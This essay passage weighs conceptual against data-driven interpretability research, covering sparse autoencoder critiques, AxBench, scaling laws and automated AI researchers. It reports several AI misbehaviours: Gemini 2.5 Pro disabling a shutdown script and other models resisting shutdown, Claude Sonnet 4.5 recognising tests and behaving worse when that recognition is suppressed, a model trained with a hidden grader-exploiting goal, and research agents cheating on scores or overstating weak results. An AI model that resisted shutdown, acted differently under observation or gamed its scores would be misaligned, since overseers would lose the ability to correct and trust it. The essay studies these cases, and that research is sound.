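Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and covered every layer of Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. It also included transcoders, which predict the output of part of a network from its input, and so describe a computation and not just activations. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion weights. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI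 laboratory up to then.

By then, the same team at Google DeepMind had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders), according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Its reasons had been accumulating since early 2025.

### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what an autoencoder would find in a network whose weights were random rather than learned. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared the trained model at each size with several random versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each table of weights the same. Another was the model before training. They also made a control in which a token received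 fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so "Paris" had different numbers each time.

They trained autoencoders on all of these, sampled 100 entries from each, and had a language model write the labels. A language model then read each label alongside passages with some words marked, and judged which markings were correct. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably better.

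This happens because a random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "Paris", and a language model can label it correctly. But that label describes the text and isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how many different tokens each entry responds to. Entropy is 0 bits for an entry that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as you would expect if the entries become more abstract. It did not rise in the random models, where the entries mostly responded to one token or a few. So the autoencoders may well have found something real in the trained models that the usual score did not detect, which is as much as Heap and colleagues claim.

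Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had warned in a 2024 essay, "Reflections on Qualitative Research", that a researcher can measure a metric rigorously and still miss the property of interest. The labelling score is clearly defined and computed on large samples, but it measures how well a label predicts activations, and people had been reading it as a measure of whether the entry is part of the model's thinking. Olah and Jermyn wanted more respect for research that looks closely at examples, at least while a field is still working out what to measure.

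Looking at examples can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, but prevented parts of them from learning. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. Some of its entries still looked convincing, such as one covering words for kindness and other good qualities in people. Its average labelling score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also did as well as the normal one at editing facts, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

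This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a direction that can turn 37 degrees can still learn a lot. The model has 2,304 activations at each layer, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a cosine of around 0.02. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. Only one test showed no difference, with the best single entry for recognising a concept such as a news topic being right 70% of the time whether or not the directions were frozen. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, like the lucky pairs among 10,000 neurons.

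### Larger dictionaries, different entries

If the features are really there, larger dictionaries should find the same ones as smaller dictionaries and add those the smaller ones missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this by inserting entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries reduced the reconstruction error, so they contained something the smaller dictionary lacked. Others were variants of entries it already had and could only replace them.

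Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and found that many of them could be broken down further. For example, an entry for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that using larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce one correct set of units, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

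Suppose a network is shown only red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. One dictionary lists the two colours and the two shapes, and another lists the four combinations. Both have four entries and can describe every input perfectly. But describing an object takes two entries from the first dictionary and only one from the second, so an autoencoder penalised for each entry it uses will favour the second, even if the network processes colour and shape separately. More pictures of the same four objects can't change that.

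Even autoencoders of the same size learn different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The resulting dictionaries had 131,000 features each but shared only about 30% of them. If dictionaries of the same model differ this much, there is little reason to expect dictionaries of different models to match.

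### When simple methods did better

An arbitrary dictionary could still be useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer studied, taken from the public labels of Gemma Scope. The first task was to detect whether a passage contains a concept. The second was steering, or changing the activations so that the model includes the concept in its answer.

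A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low rating pulls down sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

The main results, averaged over both models, were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
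|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

"Difference of averages" takes the average activations on passages with the concept and subtracts the average on passages without it. It needs no training and beat the autoencoders at both tasks.

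The last two rows show that bad labels caused some of the trouble. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the entry, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good entry, but the public label pointed to a worse one. Choosing entries this way didn't improve steering at all, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Lewis Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests disguised in ways that the training examples did not cover. A linear probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect. Probes that used autoencoder entries did worse, especially on the disguised requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to put less effort into improving autoencoders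 and more into other methods.

### What the defenders reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) argue that autoencoders scored too low on AxBench because the labels were poor. They made new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. An entry gets the label "baseball" if it tends to be active throughout posts tagged "baseball" and is rarely active in others. They kept the 50 best matches from each of eleven sites and used them to steer a Gemma 2 model. On several sites, the scores were about as good as the LoRA result in AxBench, though still below prompting.

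The improvement is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the earlier result. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the entries that matched a tag well, while AxBench covered a broad sample. Prompting also scored higher with Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, probably because a label like "baseball" is an easier request than many of the public labels. The safer conclusion is that some entries steer well and careful labelling can find them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

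AxBench's simple methods can't discover unknown concepts, because taking a difference of averages requires knowing the concept and having examples of it. A dictionary can find concepts nobody thought to look for. In a 2025 paper, Kenny Peng and colleagues recommend using autoencoders for this purpose and other methods for concepts people already know.

An experiment at Anthropic the same year gives this some support. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the systems that graded it, then challenged four teams to find the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using autoencoders among other tools. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, it is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed.

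Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and one of the researchers behind AxBench, defends interpretability more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He disputes the claim that neural networks are too complex to understand, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists aren't put off by systems much harder to study. He also rejects the claim that the field has improved nothing. Close study of how models handle word order, he says, led to better ways of encoding position, which helped models read much longer texts.

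One view Potts discusses, which is close to Kwa's, is that at this early stage, gathering evidence in a messy way yields more for the effort than stopping to work out deeper theories. He accepts that this may be reasonable for any one person, but he thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories and that someone should be working on them. His defence of interpretability therefore gives little support to cataloguing.

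Potts concedes more on safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and engineers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for near-term decisions about risk, and invest in interpretability for when those tests are no longer enough.

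### Scaling laws

The best case for tabulation comes from outside interpretability. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other two are the losses added by having a finite model and finite text.

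DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens:

- cost of finite size: 0.05
- cost of finite text: 0.25
- predicted loss: 1.99

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used roughly the same computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss will be 0.08 + 0.16 + 1.69, or 1.94 (the terms are rounded). Chinchilla beat Gopher, although it was a quarter of the size. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

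This work required careful measurement, but no theory of language or of neural networks. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a similar law and concluded that with ten times the computation you should make the model about 5.4 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found about 3.2 times. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three practical details, including how the earlier study had counted the computation in the last layer. Researchers at Epoch AI also found that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted the constants badly. The corrected law predicts 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which leaves their order unchanged. More experiments and better statistics settled both problems, as Kwa would have expected.

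The explanations came afterwards, and theorists haven't agreed on one. Three of them are:

- Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan treat learning as filling in a smooth surface from scattered points. Each extra dimension in the data makes the gaps harder to fill, so the loss falls more slowly.
- Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. If the need for the kth skill is proportional to 1/k², the skills still missing after the first n add up to about 1/n, so learning twice as many halves the remaining loss.
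- Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore attribute the law to superposition. If many features share m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two random arrows is 1/m, so doubling the width of the network halves the interference.

All three lead to power laws, so we can't distinguish them by the shape of the curve. The superposition account predicts more specifically that loss should fall in inverse proportion to width, and Liu and colleagues found roughly this in several families of open models. Here, a concept from interpretability helps explain a law that people had found by tabulating measurements.

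Scaling laws show that a field can make a lot of progress through measurement alone. But loss was unusually good to measure because training already minimises it, everyone calculates it in the same way, and researchers can test a prediction by training a larger model. The Cornish engineers with their pumping tables had the same advantage. Scaling laws also don't describe what happens inside a model, so two networks could have the same loss and work quite differently.

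### Too little data, or an unclear concept?

Heap and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results. The random and trained networks looked alike because the labelling score didn't measure what people wanted from a feature, and more data would not have fixed that. Similarly, when dictionaries disagree, someone has to decide whether "blue square" should count as one feature or two before a larger dictionary can be called closer to the truth.

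One option is to define a feature as something the network uses. To test "blue", a researcher could change the activations along its direction and see whether the network's answers change in the same way for squares and circles. If they do, "blue" should have its own entry, even though the autoencoder learns the combinations instead. The test needs very little data, but it depends on first choosing this definition.

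Some of the failures came from the method, not from the data or the concepts, and engineers can work on these in the ordinary way. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none from the same kind of data, though they accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations.

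When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real dictionaries also tend to miss rarer concepts. Anthropic's researchers checked whether their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had an entry for each London borough. The model could name every borough, but they found entries for only about 60%, and concepts that were rarer in the training text were less likely to have one. A larger dictionary trained on more text would probably include many of the missing boroughs.

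This check was possible only because London has a published list of boroughs. There is no such list of everything a language model represents, so nobody can say what share of it the 34 million entries cover.

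## How should effort be divided now?

In his reply to aysja, Kwa proposed a simple model of science that he hoped they could both roughly accept. A field produces theory by investing in data-collection technology, experiments and deconfusion. Each has diminishing returns, so where the next researcher would help most depends on how much the field has already invested in each. Kwa thinks physics and biology both had an early phase when a lack of theory held them back and deconfusion had high returns. In his view both are now fairly mature, and the bottleneck is experiments and engineering, though theory still plays a part.

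He found AI harder to place, and he gave reasons on both sides:

- People feel confused about concepts as basic as agency, which suggests that the field is young and deconfusion is valuable.
- Machine learning is a huge field. If deconfusion has diminishing returns, experiments and data should be worth more by now.
- Engineers have built impressive systems without much help from deep, simple theory.
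- Engineering alone might even be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. But aligning it would still take theory.
- Biologists know that cancer is complex, while nobody knows whether intelligence is.

Kwa wasn't sure what to conclude from these points. The one about the size of the field is the weakest, because returns to deconfusion diminish as people do more of it, and a huge field can have done very little. If nearly everyone in machine learning is running experiments and building products, conceptual work is the scarce input, which is a reason to do more of it. The point about alignment is better, because a company that only wants a more capable model may need very little theory, while someone who has to decide whether the model is safe may need a lot.

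### The value of the next unit

The formula below is invented, and nobody has measured the quantities in it, but it helps to locate the disagreement:

understanding = C^a × D^(1−a)

C is the amount of conceptual work so far. D is the amount of data, including experiments and the tools for them. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much conceptual work matters. Suppose the field has done 10 units of conceptual work and 90 of data, and a unit of either costs the same. A little calculus gives the value of one more unit, approximately:

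- one more unit of C: a × understanding / C
- one more unit of D: (1 − a) × understanding / D

Dividing the first line by the second shows that the next unit of C is worth a/(1 − a) × D/C times as much as the next unit of D. D/C is 9 here, so the next unit of C is worth about 3.9 times as much if *a* is 0.3, the same if *a* is 0.1, and about half as much if *a* is 0.05.

Two people can therefore agree about everything the field has done and still disagree about whom to hire next, because they assume different values of *a*. This explains much of the disagreement between Kwa and aysja. The best choice also changes as work accumulates. After another 30 units of conceptual work, even someone who thinks *a* is 0.3 should slightly prefer data.

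A funder who can't choose between 0.3 and 0.05 for *a* could start with a small change. Moving 5 of the 100 units from data to concepts raises understanding by 8.5% if *a* is 0.3 and lowers it by 3.3% if *a* is 0.05. Moving 20 units raises or lowers it by about 17%.

In the formula, understanding is zero if either C or D is zero, so each input needs the other. Most of the historical cases fit this. Nirenberg and Matthaei, for example, needed both an experiment and the idea that RNA carries instructions. Kwa's word "bottleneck" suggests a stricter relationship, in which more data are useless until someone finds the missing concept. If the two inputs were added instead, either could replace the other and there would be no bottleneck. The formula also treats C and D as separate, but Dufay got his concept of two electricities from an experiment, so a unit of D sometimes comes with some C.

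### Are there simple principles to find?

The value of *a* depends partly on whether a few principles explain most of what neural networks do. If they do, finding them is very valuable, but if networks are mostly enormous collections of special cases, somebody has to study the cases. aysja had only a hunch that intelligence has deep principles, and Kwa listed the question as open.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to turn a similar hope into a claim that could be proved or refuted. They imagine the set of concepts a machine uses and the set a person understands. With effort and good explanations, the person could learn some of the machine's concepts that they don't yet understand. The rest would be "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's behaviour but can't be explained to a human.

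Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, memory aids and tools. On the weak version, they can understand most of it. The analogy is with computers, where a slow machine can run any program a fast one can, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true. They also leave open which intelligences are of the relevant kind, so nobody can test the principle properly yet. But they think interpretability would be hopeless if even the weak version were false.

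A little evidence comes from chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and looked for ones that seemed missing from human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four then did better on similar positions. So people can learn at least some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts. But the researchers had kept only concepts that they could first teach to another program, so we can't tell from this result how many of AlphaZero's concepts the grandmasters would have failed to learn.

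Explanatory optimism could also be true without supporting aysja's view. The genetic code is understandable, but it is a table of 64 entries that experimenters had to fill in one at a time. A network could be like a vast version of that table, where every part is understandable but no short principle explains the whole. In that case *a* would be low, and understanding the network would mostly take patience and good tools.

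In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone can explain a model's behaviour through its neurons and circuits, as mechanistic interpretability attempts to do. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, people would have solved the problem long ago.

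They add that a summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the field's record is poor. In one example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that seemed to handle one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

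The size of neural networks is a good reason to doubt that a whole model can be summarised in a paragraph. It is a weaker reason to doubt the search for principles, because a principle doesn't have to contain the details. The equations for moving air fit on a few lines, but a forecaster needs millions of measurements and a supercomputer to apply them. Neural networks could likewise have simple principles even if specifying the networks takes terabytes.

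The remedy Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend partly supports conceptual work. They want researchers to start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they study the weather without tracing every molecule. But somebody has to discover which patterns to use. Forecasters had been drawing daily weather maps for about half a century before Norwegian meteorologists introduced the idea of a front, around 1919. (The Norwegians also had an unusually dense network of weather stations, which supports Kwa's argument.) For AI, Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which describes a model through broad patterns of activity for properties such as honesty. Such a description is also a summary, so it can miss rare cases too.

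Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has an intermediate view. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes networks as having some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks researchers have succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the tail. If this is right, *a* depends on how much someone wants to explain. A few concepts might be enough to steer a model roughly, but a guarantee has to cover the tail as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point by citing Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that you can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision".

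### How soon does a failure show?

Kwa's main complaint was about feedback, because his team at MIRI could rarely tell whether it was making progress. A second calculation, also with invented numbers, shows why feedback matters so much. Suppose you have two years to test either quick ideas, which take two weeks each and have a 1% chance of working, or slow ideas, which take a year each. You could try 52 quick ideas, with a 41% chance that at least one works. You could try only two slow ideas, and each would need a 23% chance of working to match that.

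The calculation treats all successes as equally valuable, but defenders of slow work disagree. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the DeepMind post that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. If one slow success is worth fifty quick ones, slow projects can be the better choice even if each has only a few percent chance of succeeding. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true and wants some of the field to work on slow projects, but it thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

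Data-heavy work can also lack useful feedback, because frequent measurements don't help if nobody knows what a good result would mean. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few nonzero entries. The accuracy improved, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It now thinks it learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests.

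The speed of feedback therefore depends more on whether somebody has connected the work to a test than on whether the work is conceptual. The people who predicted a fractal in a transformer's activations had such a test, and Kwa's team mostly didn't. Deconfusion probably has slower feedback on average, because its early results are things like sharper questions, which are hard to test.

### How much time is there?

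A theory that arrives after the first dangerous AI systems can't help align them. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and preferably within two to five, because it takes seriously the chance that AGI will come that soon. Physicists waited decades for the concepts that explained Kepler's third law. There are many more researchers now, and they can work faster, but there is no reason to expect them to find a missing concept by a funder's deadline.

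You can account for a deadline in the formula by multiplying the value of conceptual work by its chance of arriving in time. If *a* is 0.3 and data would always arrive in time, the next unit of C is still the better choice as long as that chance is above 26%. If *a* is 0.05, the next unit of C is a poor choice even without a deadline, and a deadline lowers its value further.

Data can also go out of date, because a catalogue of one model's features may not carry over to the next. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants a deeper understanding that will still apply. He argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working if you understand why it works, or at least that you may get a warning before it fails. He compares working without that understanding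 to fixing broken software by changing likely-sounding settings until it runs again.

Nanda's team thinks that if AGI comes soon, it will probably look fairly similar to today's language models, and that careful study of current models will carry over. A short timeline therefore favours measurement, because a theory has less time to mature and the data has less time to become obsolete. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years, and expects it to work quite differently, has good reason to prefer conceptual work.

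### Researchers who reject the choice

Some researchers think that dividing effort between concepts and data is the wrong starting point. *EIS II* (Casper, 2023) takes an engineer's view of interpretability and opens with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users found that Google's image software had labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice puts great effort into analysing the network, finds the neurons and weights that seem responsible, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her hypothesis. When somebody edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, it starts classifying gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training pictures and notices that very few show Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly fixes the problem.

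Casper concludes that interpretability is only a means to an end, and that people should judge its tools by the same standard as any other way of improving a model. By that standard, "The dataset has this bias, so the model probably will too" is as legitimate an insight as the discovery of a circuit. On this view, a funder should ask what a project lets someone build or fix, rather than how much understanding it adds.

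Bob's success is fictional. A reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. The parable also starts after users have noticed the fault. Bob would have had no reason to look at the training pictures if the model had been deceptive, behaving well in every test but set to behave badly later. Casper accepts that such deception is probably a big concern, but he denies that studying a model's mechanisms is the only way to address it. He adds that AI could cause immense harm in many ways without deception.

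Google DeepMind's programme is similar but gives more detail about how to choose projects. A team should pick a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. It then needs a proxy task that tracks this goal and that it can measure on today's models. It should try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers may also follow their curiosity for a fixed period (DeepMind's team aims for two weeks), but they should then look for a task that could show whether their insight is real. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

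*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in its activations that seemed to represent "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts. They didn't need a theory of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

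But the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case Nanda's team could have caused the 8% itself. The team doesn't think this happened, but lists it as an important possibility to check. Checking it requires knowing what a direction represents, a question people have been trying to clear up for years.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, so that it could finish a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, Nanda's team suspected a simpler cause: the instructions conflicted, and the model sometimes put the maths first. When they added an instruction that shutdown takes absolute priority, the model always complied. A theory of agency would probably have added little here. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally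 resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the same explanation may not cover every model.

The DeepMind post also includes evidence against its own advice. A project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they found a direction that seemed to correspond to the character, which let them ask testable questions, such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to trick. If they had insisted on a measurable task from the start, the project might have failed. The post attributes the success partly to the team's good taste and its early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

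Gao defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares it to using a debugger to look directly at what a program is doing, instead of adding print statements and guessing. He thinks this matters most when outward behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. He also thinks the work already has good feedback. A 2022 analysis of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names found a circuit of over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is inexact because his team trains new models that are built to be simpler inside.

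According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can think of. He takes this as a reason to improve the methods. He accepts that the measures have flaws, but doesn't think those flaws are what currently holds the field back. So someone can want complete understanding and still think that defining it better is a low priority. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They want philosophy to be a continuing partner in clarifying the field's concepts, not something researchers turn to afterwards. Each position may be right about different measures. Trying to score above zero on a strict test seems safe even if the test is defined a little vaguely, but higher labelling scores would not have fixed the problem that those scores rated random networks as highly as trained ones.

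Commenters on Gao's post disagreed about whether full understanding is possible. One argued that AI systems take in much of reality's detail, which is more than any person could hold, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another thought full understanding was worth pursuing because methods that take less effort are limited. A model trained to avoid setting off an alarm may learn to hide whatever the alarm detects, and methods based on a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

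These camps are closer in practice than the titles of their posts suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says only that the next researcher should probably work on something more practical. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, argues that each side gets something right and misses something. None of them recommends cataloguing activations without a purpose or spending a year on thought without experiments. They disagree mostly about how long a researcher may go without a practical result.

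### Can AI systems do the research?

All of this assumes that human researchers are the scarce resource. One of Gao's defenders thought ambitious interpretability could lead somewhere with ten years of effort "plus maybe lots of AI labour". AI systems can already do some research, but are much better at some kinds than others.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the results. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

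(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

On all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults that the people covered, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

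Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is biased towards the agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so agents can fail many times and still be cheaper. For work of this kind, human guidance may soon add very little.

But the agents depended on earlier conceptual work. People had already decided that flattery is a distinct fault, worked out what counts as an instance, and built tests for it. The agents also stayed close to published work, and 98% of their methods for dealing with flattery were variations on one approach. When they optimised a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so somebody had to know to use several different ones. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to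 open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to that. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to a leading conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but when the original authors reviewed its papers, both clearly rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

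The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those the authors had taken. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

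Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. A second run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software around it, had nearly all the same problems, so they aren't limited to one system. Both papers were experimental, so Kirgis and colleagues were not testing deconfusion. But the agents were worst at noticing that a question was unproductive and finding a better one, which is roughly the part of deconfusion that Kwa also found hardest.

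Conceptual work is also harder to evaluate, which is how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes it from experimental work in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. You can rerun an experiment or test its prediction on a new model. With a conceptual proposal, such as a new account of what a goal is, you mostly have to judge the argument, and experts often disagree for years. Carlsmith thinks it makes sense to automate experimental work first, and hopes the results will help people automate conceptual work safely.

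The problem gets worse as AI labour becomes cheaper. If agents propose a thousand definitions of "feature" in a week and a researcher needs a day to assess each, assessing them all takes almost three years. An AI could help, but then someone has to decide whether to trust its judgement. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. They could catch this because the task had fixed rules, whereas a misleading philosophical argument breaks no rule that a program can check.

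Some conceptual results are easy to check. A computer can verify the steps of a formal proof, and an afternoon of experiments can refute a theory that predicts the shape of a network's activations. AI systems may therefore speed up conceptual work that ends in a proof or a prediction long before they speed up other conceptual work.

Cheaper data doesn't change the best way to split money between conceptual work and experiments, so it isn't by itself a reason for people to leave experiments to machines and spend their own time on concepts. Suppose agents make data ten times cheaper, so that the money that used to buy 90 units of D now buys 900. The next unit of C is then worth about 39 times the next unit of D if *a* is 0.3, and almost 5 times as much if *a* is 0.05. But a unit of D also costs a tenth of what it did, which offsets the change in relative value. Conceptual work should still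 get 30% of the money if *a* is 0.3, or 5% if *a* is 0.05.

That result depends on the shape of the formula. If concepts and data only work in fixed proportions, say 3 units of concepts for every 7 of data, conceptual work should get 30% of the money when the prices are equal and 81% when data cost a tenth as much. If cheap data can replace concepts, conceptual work's share should shrink. So the cheaper experiments get, the more it matters how easily one input can replace the other. Neither Kwa nor aysja discussed this.

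Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that a person chooses or builds the tests, agents search for methods at a scale no person could match, and people refine the results. Interpretability researchers can't divide their work this way yet because they lack an agreed test of understanding to give the agents.
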